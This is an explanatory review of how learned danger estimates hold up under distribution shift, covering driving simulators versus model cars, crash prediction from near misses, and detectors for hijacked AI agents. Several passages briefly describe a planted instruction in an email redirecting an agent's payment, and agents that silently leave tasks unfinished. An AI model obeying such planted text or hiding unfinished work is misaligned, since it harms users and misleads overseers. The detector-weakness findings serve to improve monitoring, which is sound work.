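# Do Learned Danger Estimates Hold Up After Deployment? Evidence from Driving, Robots and AI Agents

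## What a danger estimate is and how a change of environment can spoil it

A danger estimate is a learned number or label that expresses how likely or severe harm is for a given state, action or whole system. Automated machines and programs use these estimates to decide when to slow down, stop or hand control to a person. A self-driving car may compute its chance of collision many times a second. A robot arm's controller may assign an expected penalty to each movement. For an AI agent (a language model that acts by calling software tools), a second model may score how harmful the agent's next command would be. In all these systems, a training procedure fits the estimate to examples with known outcomes, rather than an engineer writing it as a rule.

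The examples used to learn a danger estimate seldom come from the place where it will be used. Collisions are rare and expensive, so engineers collect them in simulators. Attacks on agents are hard to find among ordinary sessions, so researchers stage them in a sandbox (an isolated copy of a computer system) or assemble them into a test set. In production, which means real use by real users, the roads, objects and requests are different. A difference between the situations an estimate was learned from and those it is later used in is called distribution shift. The part caused by differences between a simulator and the physical world is called the sim-to-real gap. A common remedy for this gap is domain randomization, which means training across many simulators with varied physical parameters so that the real world may fall within the range they cover.

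### Probabilities, costs and scores

A danger estimate is easiest to interpret when it is a probability of failure. For example, as a car approaches a junction, a model uses the camera image and the car's speed to estimate a 4% chance of hitting something within two seconds. Anyone with enough records can check such estimates. About 4 in 100 of the moments rated at 4% should end in a collision, provided the car carries on as before.

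Robots more often use a cost model, a function that assigns a penalty to unsafe states or actions. For example, an arm pushing a plug into a socket might get one penalty point for every moment it presses too hard. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, list excessive force, jamming and damage among the hazards of such work, and note that an early error may not cause a problem until a later contact. Because the current penalty does not reflect such delayed harm, a cost critic predicts the total future penalty instead. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) write C(s, a) for the expected immediate cost of action a in state s. The cost-to-go is the sum of those costs over the remaining steps under a given policy, the rule by which the system picks its actions. Training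 can then hold the predicted total below a limit, which makes the task a constrained decision problem. The total is in penalty points, so a prediction of 3 may mean three light scrapes or one crushed connector, depending on the penalties the cost model assigns.

A danger estimate for a software agent usually comes from a classifier with a threshold. Suppose an agent reads a user's mail and pays bills, and a message contains a planted instruction to send money elsewhere. A detector reads the record of the agent's tool calls, τ, and gives it a score, f(τ). *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) defines the rule as flagging the session when f(τ) reaches the threshold θ. Such detectors include guard models, which judge whether an agent's input, output or proposed action is harmful. Permission checkers are guard models that approve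 or block a coding agent's actions in place of the user. The score need not be a probability, so a 0.7 may mean only that a session is more suspicious than one scored 0.6.

A system can use any of these estimates by braking, stopping or blocking an action when the estimate exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the threshold by hand, by weighing how serious each kind of error is, or by using a sample of past scores, as conformal methods do. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that the system treats as safe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags or blocks. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate.

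### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely estimated risks match observed frequencies. If an estimate is well calibrated, about 10% of the events it gives a 10% risk occur. Discrimination is the ability to rank dangerous cases above safe ones, regardless of the exact risk values. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (or AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn dangerous case scores higher than a randomly drawn safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

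A model can have calibration or discrimination without the other. Halving every risk estimate from a good model leaves the ranking of cases unchanged but makes every estimate too low. A model that gives every case the average risk is calibrated, but its estimates don't separate dangerous cases from safe ones.

How many cases exceed a risk threshold depends on how well the risk estimates are calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease, which other researchers had tested on two million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would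 select 206.

A threshold on a score that is not a probability also depends on the environment, because it works only as long as the scores of safe and dangerous cases stay where they were relative to it. Abbasi and colleagues tested this on synthetic agent sessions from five domains. They held out each domain in turn, trained a detector on the other four, set its threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data, and tested it on the held-out domain, where every tool was new. The detector still ranked cases well, with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.959, but its error rates at the fixed threshold changed. The false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% on familiar domains to between 4.6% and 10.6% in the medical, coding and web domains. In banking and email, the detector instead missed 65.5% and 38% of attacks, respectively. Because the scores drifted up in some domains and down in others, raising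 or lowering the threshold across all of them would not have fixed the problem.

### Four changes of environment

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) separates two kinds of shift by what stays fixed. In covariate shift, the inputs the system observes change, but the chance of harm for a given input stays the same. In prior probability shift, also called label shift, the base rate (how often the dangerous event occurs among all cases) changes, but dangerous cases still look as they did, and so do safe ones.

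Suppose only the inputs change, as when a collision predictor moves from a district with empty lanes and crowded junctions to one with only crowded junctions. If its estimates were right for each situation, they still are, but its AUROC probably falls because the easy comparisons between empty lanes and crowded junctions are gone. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves more generally that a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated when only the distribution of inputs changes, while its discrimination, which AUROC measures, can rise or fall.

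The word "perfectly" matters there because a learned model is accurate mainly where it had data. As *Shift Happens* (2021) notes, new inputs alone can hurt any classifier that is less than optimal. Abbasi and colleagues showed this with a detector that reads the sequence of an agent's tool calls. When they hid the tool names at test time and left the sessions otherwise unchanged, AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and the false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. This happened because the detector's input value for unknown tools never appeared in the training sessions, so training had never adjusted the detector's response to it. A variant trained with randomly hidden names kept its false-alarm rate at 7% or below, though its ranking still got worse.

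When the base rate changes, a hijack detector receives the same kinds of attacks and ordinary sessions in new proportions. Its calibration fails, but its miss rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC stay the same, because each is calculated from dangerous or safe cases separately or by comparing one with the other.

Van Amsterdam argues that the direction of cause and effect determines which of these two descriptions fits a given estimate. A prognosis predicts a later outcome from its causes, and the mix of causes differs between hospitals. A diagnosis infers a disease from its symptoms, and hospitals differ in how common the disease is. By that reasoning, a collision forecast resembles a prognosis, and a detector that infers a hijack from its traces resembles a diagnosis. Van Amsterdam examined published validations of heart-disease models and found, as predicted, that discrimination varied more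 from place to place for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, though the evidence is thin because only 11 of the 342 usable models were diagnostic. The argument also implies that if neither calibration nor discrimination changes between two sites, the most likely explanation is that the sites hardly differed. A safety test with that result is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

**A different relation between situation and harm.** *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) uses the standard term, concept shift, for a change in the probability of the outcome given the input. For example, being twenty metres behind a braking lorry is survivable on dry asphalt but much more dangerous on ice. If the camera cannot distinguish ice from a wet road, the same input calls for a different danger estimate. Much of the sim-to-real gap is concept shift, because a model trained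 in a simulator with the wrong friction learns the wrong consequences even for scenes it perceives correctly. Either property of the estimate can fail, and finding the error requires observing outcomes in the new environment, since rearranging the old data cannot reveal it.

Acting on a danger estimate changes the data that the system later collects. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term performative prediction for models whose outputs influence or cause the outcome they forecast. Suppose a car estimates a 30% collision risk at each of a thousand junctions, brakes at all of them, and hits something five times. The observed collision rate is 0.5%, although 30% may have been a fair estimate of the risk without braking. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes such predictions as aiming to invalidate themselves, and warns that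 simply retraining on the resulting records introduces bias. In this example, the retrained model would learn that such junctions are safe.

The ordinary measures can then make a harmful model look good and a useful one look worse. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model with good calibration both before and after its introduction cannot have been useful for decisions, because outcomes did not change. They also construct a case in which a hospital reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours respond better to the treatment, so the rule withholds it from the patients it would help. Those patients die sooner, as predicted, and the model's AUC rises. In the arrangement closest to an emergency brake, nobody had the intervention before and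 high-risk cases now get it, and a beneficial model's AUC falls. The proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy that treated everyone alike, but the mechanism does not obviously depend on either assumption.

Actions also decide which states come next. Ross and colleagues study programs that learn to copy an expert. A program that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps on its own, because one slip can lead to states the expert never visited. At an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.1 if slips did not affect later states, and the worst case is 10. In their remedy, DAgger, the program acts, the expert gives the right action for each state it reaches, and those answers are added to the training data. Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to T, as long as the expert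 could recover from a slip within a few steps. A danger estimate fitted to recordings of careful driving has the same weakness, because the recordings contain few skids and the estimate matters most once the car is skidding.

### One detector at two base rates

A change of base rate has a large effect, and it is the only one of the four changes with an exact correction. Suppose a detector misses 10% of dangerous cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. Its makers tune it on a test set in which 20% of the cases are dangerous, then deploy it where 0.1% are.

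| Per 100,000 cases | Base rate 20% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases | 20,000 | 100 |
| Caught | 18,000 | 90 |
| Missed | 2,000 | 10 |
| Safe cases | 80,000 | 99,900 |
| False alarms | 4,000 | 4,995 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The detector has not changed, but there are now so many safe cases that false alarms on 5% of them far outnumber the 90 real catches. To get back to 82% correct alarms with the same miss rate, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 5,000. Whether 55 false alarms for each true one are tolerable depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes, which is little if it only adds a line to a log and considerable if it makes a car brake hard on a motorway.

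Odds make the arithmetic shorter. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a base rate of 20% is odds of 0.25 and a base rate of 0.1% is odds of about 0.001. An alarm multiplies the odds by the ratio of the catch rate to the false-alarm rate, here 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. That gives 4.5, or 82%, in the test set and 0.018, or 1.8%, in use. To carry any estimated risk from one base rate to another:

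new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old base rate)

In the example, the factor is roughly 1/250. A risk of 90% on the test set (odds of 9) becomes 3.5% in use. To make the system stop at an actual risk of 50%, an engineer must set the threshold on the uncorrected output at 99.6%.

In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker derive the same correction for any number of classes, assuming that the observations within each class keep the distribution they had in training. The old outputs must also be sound probabilities at the old base rate, and the new base rate must be known. If it is unknown, they offer an iterative procedure that estimates it from unlabelled new cases. In a trial on artificial data, with a classifier trained on classes of equal size, the procedure estimated a true rate of 10% as 14.7%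 and still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. The trial did not test rates below 10%, and an estimate that is off by a few percentage points would be useless where the true rate is one in a thousand.

The assumption that the classes themselves stay unchanged fails more often than the simple formula suggests, and for forecasts it may not even make sense. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the example of weather. Today's atmosphere produces tomorrow's rain, so one cannot vary how often it rains while holding fixed what the atmosphere looks like before rain. Much the same is true of a collision predictor. Van Calster and colleagues report a case where the correction would have made the estimates worse. A model for blocked coronary arteries was developed in centres where 31% of patients had the condition and applied in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The formula would have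 raised every patient's odds by a factor of about 1.75, but the model's estimates in Innsbruck were already too high.

With AI agents, a detector's false-alarm rate depends on which kinds of harmless sessions it monitors. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested has an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of sessions are attacks, 7.6% of its alarms are correct. That share rises to 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary ones and falls to 3.9% if they are all "hard negatives", harmless sessions that the detector is much worse at telling from attacks. If the mix in a deployment is unknown, there is no single false-alarm rate to put into the formula.

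Published tests rarely show how a detector's performance changes with how common attacks or failures are. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the eleven varied the share. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) presents and tests a monitor for agents that silently leave a task unfinished. Of the 660 test runs, 596 had failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would be right about 90% of the time. The paper's threshold allows the monitor to flag 10% of successful runs. At that rate, in a service where 1% of runs fail, fewer than one alarm in ten would be right even if the monitor caught every failure. Naagarajan and Streif sensibly conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review and that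 people should decide which ones failed.

### The rule of three

Low base rates also make an estimate hard to check. Suppose a system runs n independent trials without a harmful event. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So, at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, which after 1,000 trials without harm is one harmful event in every 333 trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

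*Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher, an automated fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To measure a rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take some 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more frequent, and Kalra and Paddock think a few million miles could be enough to test those rates.

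The bound holds only for the conditions of the trials, so a million failure-free runs in a simulator limit the failure rate only in that simulator. The count also has to be made within each subgroup that matters, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes for age groups in drug trials. If 30,000 trips include no collisions but only 300 of them were in snow, the collision rate in snow could still be as high as 1%. A count of zero also means little if nobody looked properly for harm. In *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, how thorough the detection methods were comes before how many patients took part.

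Testing a danger estimate, rather than the system's record of harm, requires dangerous cases, and at a base rate of 0.1% only one case in a thousand is dangerous. Finding 30 of them in ordinary use means establishing the truth about some 30,000 cases, including those that raised no alarm, and a detector that catches all 30 may still have a miss rate of nearly 10%. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. At this base rate, that requires about 200,000 cases with known outcomes, all from the environment in question.

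## Failure predictors moved from a driving simulator to a physical car

A failure predictor (also called a "misbehaviour predictor") is a danger estimate that runs alongside a self-driving program and warns that the program is about to make a serious mistake. Researchers have tested many of these predictors only in simulators. To find out whether the results hold elsewhere, they have to repeat the tests on a physical vehicle, which a model car makes affordable. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16 scale electric car with a digital twin that simulated the car, its camera and its track.

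### How the predictors work

These predictors need no examples of crashes. They learn what normal driving looks like and treat departures from it as a sign of danger:

1. Engineers record normal driving, such as laps in sunny weather, and train the predictor on it.
2. For each camera frame, the predictor computes a score for how unfamiliar the image is or how uncertain the steering network is.
3. Because one odd frame seldom matters, the predictor takes the mean or the maximum of the scores over about a second.
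4. Engineers fit a gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive quantities) to the scores from normal driving and set the threshold at a high percentile of that curve.
5. When a later score exceeds the threshold, the predictor raises an alarm. In tests, the alarm counts as a success if it comes shortly before the car leaves the road, typically one to three seconds.

The predictors differ mainly in how they compute the score. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. The score is the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, so it is high when a network trained on sunny roads is given an image of a snowy one. ThirdEye computes its score from attention maps, which mark the parts of the image that most influence the steering network.

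Other methods measure how much several steering predictions for the same image disagree. In Monte Carlo dropout, one network makes all the predictions, with a random selection of its neurons switched off each time. In a deep ensemble, the predictions come from separate copies of the network that started training from different random values. If the N predictions are y₁ to y_N and their mean is μ, the uncertainty is their variance:

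σ² = (1/N) Σ (yₙ − μ)²

A threshold at the 99th percentile should raise an alarm in 1% of normal one-second windows, or 36 false alarms per hour. A threshold at the 99.999th percentile would raise one about every 28 hours, but only if the fitted curve is accurate far above most of the recorded scores. The procedure doesn't use data from failures, so it doesn't set the share of failures that will be missed.

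In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) compared the four methods on 265 failures in Udacity's driving simulator. Some failures came from weather that was not in the steering network's training data, and others came from deliberately faulty networks. The figures below are averages over warnings given one, two and three seconds before a failure.

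| Predictor | Share of alarms that were right | Share of failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle (autoencoder) | 60% | 79% |
| ThirdEye (attention maps) | 24% | 88% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 78% | 94% |
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 96% | 94% |

SelfOracle caught 95% of failures in extreme weather but only 57% of those caused by faulty networks. A faulty network can leave the road on a sunny day, when the camera images look normal and an autoencoder detects nothing unusual. This result seems to favour predictors with access to the network's internals, but such access does not always improve prediction. For a driving planner called VAD, *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.868 using the planner's internal representations and 0.924 using only the car's state, the driving command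 and the planned path.

The 2024 figures probably overstate how well the methods work. Grewal and colleagues report each method's results at whichever of five thresholds worked best on the test failures. The test also included only three normal drives and 265 failures, so a much smaller share of alarms would be correct in ordinary driving, where failures are rarer. The whole comparison used one simulator.

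### The small car and its twin

In *Mind the Gap!*, the car had to follow the centre of an 11-metre loop, 52 cm wide, at up to 5 km/h, with no obstacles or other vehicles. Stocco and colleagues matched the simulated camera to the real one in field of view, frame rate and height, and built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one. They trained three published steering networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, once on 30 hand-driven laps in the simulator and once on 30 laps of the physical track. The study therefore tested whether the conclusions of simulated testing carry over to the physical car, without moving a trained network or fitted threshold unchanged from one environment to the other.

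All six networks then drove 50 laps without leaving the track. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6% per lap.

Comparing the quality of driving was harder, because the simulator records the car's distance from the centre line, while the physical car stores only images, steering and throttle. Stocco and colleagues estimated the distance by neural rendering, in which a network generates realistic images. They trained CycleGAN, an image-translation network, on 5,361 simulated and 6,639 real images, which did not have to show matching scenes. They then drove the simulated car along five lines at known distances from the centre and used CycleGAN to make the resulting images realistic. Another network learned to estimate the car's position from these images, using the correct positions from the simulator. Its average error on 6,638 real photographs was 2.34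 cm, or about 4% of the road's width. The researchers had placed the car by hand on the same five lines for those photographs, so the check is less informative about a moving car or about positions between the lines.

To provoke failures, the researchers altered the camera images while the car was driving. They applied 19 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog, snow and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. They also tried adversarial attacks, which add a computed pattern to every image to push the steering left or right. They ran 642 one-lap tests, half of them on the physical car. The fog and snow were image filters even on the physical car, so they did not affect its grip on the road.

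### What carried over

In undisturbed driving, the distributions of steering angles in the simulator and on the physical car were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of paths differed. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues point out that a test of steering predictions alone would have missed this, because small steering differences and motor delays add up along the track.

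Uncertainty was also higher on the physical car, by a negligible amount for DAVE-2 and a large amount for Epoch. Such a rise would cause more false alarms in a predictor of the kind described above if its threshold was set in the simulator. It is unclear how much of the rise comes from the physical world, because the networks had different training data and the researchers used 64 dropout passes in the simulator but 16 on the car.

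The image corruptions caused about as many failures on the car as in the simulator, but the failures on the car were worse. Of 285 combinations of network, corruption and strength, 88 led to a clean lap in the simulator and 79 on the car. The car left the track for good in 152 laps in the simulator and 191 on the real track, and it strayed but recovered in 45 and 15. On a severity scale that also counts how early the failure came, 58% of the combinations scored the same, 27% scored worse on the car and 15% scored worse in the simulator. Some of that agreement was to be expected, because the weather filters made the networks fail in almost every case.

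Whether the networks drove better in the simulator or on the car depended on the type of disturbance. When the lighting changed, they completed 18 of 45 laps cleanly in the simulator and only 7 on the car. With reduced resolution, they did slightly better on the car. Adversarial attacks were also less effective on the car, where the networks completed 14 of 36 laps cleanly, compared with 4 in the simulator. None of the 36 attacks did more damage on the car. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the natural noise in real images disrupts the pattern computed for the attack.

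### Did uncertainty in the simulator foretell failures on the car?

A failure that appears only on the physical car is the dangerous kind, because simulated testing has already cleared the system. Stocco and colleagues looked at 86 tests that had ended in a clean lap in the simulator. On the car, 25 of them (29%) failed. The researchers then split the 86 at each network's median uncertainty in the simulator:

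| Uncertainty in the simulator | Tests | Failed on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 42 | 21 (50%) |
| Below the median | 44 | 4 (9%) |

Uncertainty in the simulator therefore helped to rank the tests by their risk on the car, but distance from the centre line did not. A team that repeated only the high-uncertainty tests would halve its work on the track and miss 4 of the 25 failures, or 16%. The paper's figure of 5% for missed failures is the same four divided by all 86 tests.

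The result has limitations. DAVE-2 accounts for 16 of the 25 failures, and Epoch for one. Stronger corruptions presumably raise both the uncertainty and the chance of failure, so a tester might do nearly as well by picking the strongest corruptions, without measuring uncertainty. The paper compares uncertainty only with steering and lane position. It also uses an average over a whole lap to choose tests, which is a different task from warning a moving car three seconds before it leaves the road.

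### Retraining with data from the field

If normal scores are higher in the new environment, the obvious remedy is to retrain the predictor there. Driving in the field produces plenty of images, but they have no labels to show which alarms were false. In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella describe software that stores a frame as a probable false alarm if the autoencoder raises an alarm while the steering network's uncertainty is low or the car is close to the centre of the road. The software then retrains the autoencoder, giving more weight to the images that the autoencoder had rebuilt badly.

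In the best configuration, probable false alarms fell from an average of 149 frames per track to 11 when the check used steering uncertainty and to 3 when it used road position. The retrained predictors also caught 91% of failures in rain three seconds in advance, up from 73%.

Stocco and Tonella intend the method for gradual changes in normal conditions, but the "field" in their experiment was again the Udacity simulator, and they counted false alarms in the same sunny weather used for the original training. The experiment shows that retraining helps with scenes that were rare in the training data, such as particular bends. It does not show recovery after a move to a physical car, where road position would have to be estimated and the uncertainty threshold would need refitting. Stocco and Tonella acknowledge that if the predictor raises an alarm at a truly abnormal scene but the car copes,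 retraining on that scene may make the predictor less sensitive to similar ones later.

### Paired tests since 2025

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, fixed two weaknesses of the earlier study. They tracked the small car to within a millimetre with motion-capture cameras instead of estimating its position from images, and they trained one DAVE-2 network on images from the physical car and ran it unchanged in every environment. A second driving system used lidar (laser distance measurement) and hand-written planning rules.

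Two hybrid setups fall between the simulator and the physical test. In "vehicle-in-the-loop" testing, the physical car moves but receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the car uses its own sensors, and software inserts virtual obstacles into the data. The table shows failed runs on a course with obstacles in and just after a bend, and on a different track in an unfamiliar room.

| System and course | Simulator | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Physical test |
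|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles near a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The runs are few, but the simulator was wrong in both directions, and it was completely wrong about the camera network on both courses. When the researchers gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles, its failures on the physical car disappeared, so the fault was in perception. The simulated car also travelled 30% farther than the physical one when given the same throttle commands.

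The experiments cast doubt on how researchers usually score failure predictors, although they did not include one. Even if a predictor catches every failure in the simulator, those failures might never happen on the car, and the test might leave out the ones that do.

Newer work still relies heavily on simulated results. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents monitors that learn which planned paths are likely to end in a collision and trigger the brakes, and tests them in a simulator that responds to the car's actions. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes its uncertainty score as a heuristic for detecting failures, not a calibrated probability of failure. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) reports extensive tests on a physical vehicle of a monitor that looks for objects unlike those in the training data and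 switches to a simpler, rule-based way of detecting obstacles when it finds one. Such tests can show that a monitor works on a vehicle, but checking whether its error rates in simulation were right requires a paired comparison of simulator and vehicle results.

### From a closed track to a road

A small car is good for finding false assumptions in a simulator because it has a real camera, delays in its motors, a battery that runs down and wheels that can slip, and crashing it costs little. According to the 2025 study, full-size cars and industrial simulators will probably have similar problems, though of a different size, and the imperfect graphics of the study's own simulator may have exaggerated the gap.

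These numbers do not transfer to road traffic. A three-second warning covers about 4 metres at 5 km/h but 40 metres at 48 km/h (30 mph). A full-size car differs from the model car in mass and suspension, and on these tracks no pedestrians step out and no other drivers react to the car. The failure rates also depend on how often the researchers blurred an image or placed an obstacle, so they cannot be converted into crashes per mile. Calculating that rate requires records from public roads.

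There is little direct evidence on whether small cars can stand in for full-size ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) classified 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 76 involved full-size vehicles and 9 involved small vehicles or robots, but only one was about whether a small vehicle is suitable for such tests. The review recommends pairing simulated and physical runs and reporting false passes and false failures separately, because a false pass can leave a dangerous fault undetected, while a false failure mostly wastes engineers' time.

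## Crash predictions compared with crashes on public roads

Unlike tests with model cars, public roads provide a count of real crashes over a known distance or period. Researchers have tried to predict such counts from near misses and from simulated traffic. They have also trained networks to predict individual collisions from dashcam video. A match between predicted and recorded crashes is good evidence only if the prediction was made without using the crash record, and some of the closest matches do not meet this condition.

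### From near misses to an expected number of crashes

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so researchers can observe many of them in a short time. Analysts usually measure how close two vehicles came to crashing by time to collision (TTC), the time until they would touch if both kept their current speed and direction. A car doing 10 metres per second, 20 metres behind a stopped van, has a TTC of two seconds. At junctions, where paths cross at an angle, analysts calculate TTC by dividing the distance between the vehicles' outlines, measured along their relative motion, by their relative speed. A related measure, post-encroachment time, is the time between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another entering it.

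Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates how often events occur that are more extreme than any in the data, such as record floods. Applied to traffic, it treats a crash as a near miss whose TTC has shrunk to zero:

1. Analysts find the smallest TTC in each encounter and put a minus sign in front of it, so that higher values are more dangerous and a crash is zero.
2. They choose a threshold u, such as −1.5 seconds, and keep only the encounters above it.
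3. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which these encounters exceed the threshold. Its scale σ describes how spread out they are, and its shape ξ how quickly the tail thins out.
4. They calculate the chance R of reaching zero and scale it up from the observation period to a year.

R = (1 − ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The method needs no crash records, but it assumes that crashes lie on the same curve as near misses. A crash in which the driver falls asleep and never brakes may not fit that curve. The predicted number of crashes is also sensitive to the fitted parameters. When ξ is negative, the curve ends at u − σ/ξ, and if that point is below zero, the method predicts zero crashes.

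*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) compares such predictions with police records from five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. The near misses came from simulations in which a network drove the cars through each junction for five separate hours. The network was trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries and was not tuned to Leeds. The researchers either fitted a curve to each hour and averaged the five predictions, or fitted one curve to all five hours. The table gives crashes per year at four of the junctions.

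| Junction | Recorded, 2021–2023 | 95% interval for the true rate | Predicted, separate fits | Predicted, one fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 | 0.21–2.92 | 1.79 | 0.01 |
| c | 0.67 | 0.08–2.41 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| d | 2.67 | 1.15–5.25 | 4.25 | 2.11 |
| e | 0.33 | 0.01–1.86 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

Separate fits put the predictions for all five junctions inside the intervals, while a single fit did so for three. At junction c, the single curve ended about 0.2 seconds short of contact, which implied that crashes were impossible there, although the junction had two in three years.

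The test was easy to pass because each interval is based on one to eight crashes. Guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have passed at all five. Guessing one a year would have given an average error of 0.53, lower than the 0.61 for the separate fits and the 0.56 for the single fit. The near misses did provide a ranking, which correctly put junction d first. The absolute numbers are harder to trust, because Liu and colleagues simulated morning rush-hour traffic and scaled the result to every hour of the year, including nights, which should have made the predictions too high. If the predictions still match the recorded crashes, another error may be lowering them.

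A conventional simulator, in which cars follow hand-written rules, produced no valid prediction above zero at any of the five junctions. Earlier studies had obtained useful predictions from the same kind of rules, but only after calibrating them on vehicle paths recorded at the junctions being studied, which planners can't do for a junction that hasn't been built.

Studies of real near misses are encouraging but leave much uncertainty. *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* reports a promising relationship between estimates from post-encroachment times and observed crash counts, but the estimates varied widely, and a simulation suggested that a few weeks of observation would be needed. *Validating the Bayesian hierarchical extreme value model for traffic conflict-based crash estimation* (2021) reports that its model is valid for lane changes on freeways. In *A cross-comparison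 of different extreme value modeling techniques* (2024), how well models with a single near-miss measure performed depended on which measure the analysts chose. Analysts need a crash record to see which measure works best, so they have to choose one in advance on a new road.

Driverless cars record many near misses because their sensors track every vehicle around them. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applied the method to sensor data from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The area had no reliable crash data, so the study compared predicted with observed near misses at different levels of severity. The model predicted too few mild near misses and too many severe ones. This casts doubt on its crash predictions, which extrapolate beyond the most severe near misses. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes later work that extends this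 kind of estimate to the crash risk of whole road corridors.

### Simulators tuned to the crash record

Researchers could count crashes in a traffic simulator instead of extrapolating if its cars crashed as often as real ones. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reported such a simulator for a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that had the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. In about 15,000 simulated hours, its cars had 12.5 crashes per 100,000 kilometres, compared with 12.1 on the real roundabout. The mix of crash types, such as sideswipes and rear-end collisions, also resembled that in police reports from 2016 to 2020.

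The way the simulator works explains most of this agreement. A network trained on recorded vehicle paths predicts how every car will move next. Left alone, it causes far too many crashes, because its training data contain few dangerous moments from which it could learn how drivers escape them. Yan and colleagues therefore added a second network that steers cars apart just before a collision, and a rule that lets some collisions happen anyway. They set the probability of letting one happen by running the simulator, comparing its crash rate with the real one and correcting:

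new probability = old probability × (recorded crash rate ÷ simulated crash rate)

They repeated this until the rates agreed, and then adjusted the probability of each crash type to match the police reports. The agreement in crash rate and type is therefore a result of this tuning rather than a successful forecast.

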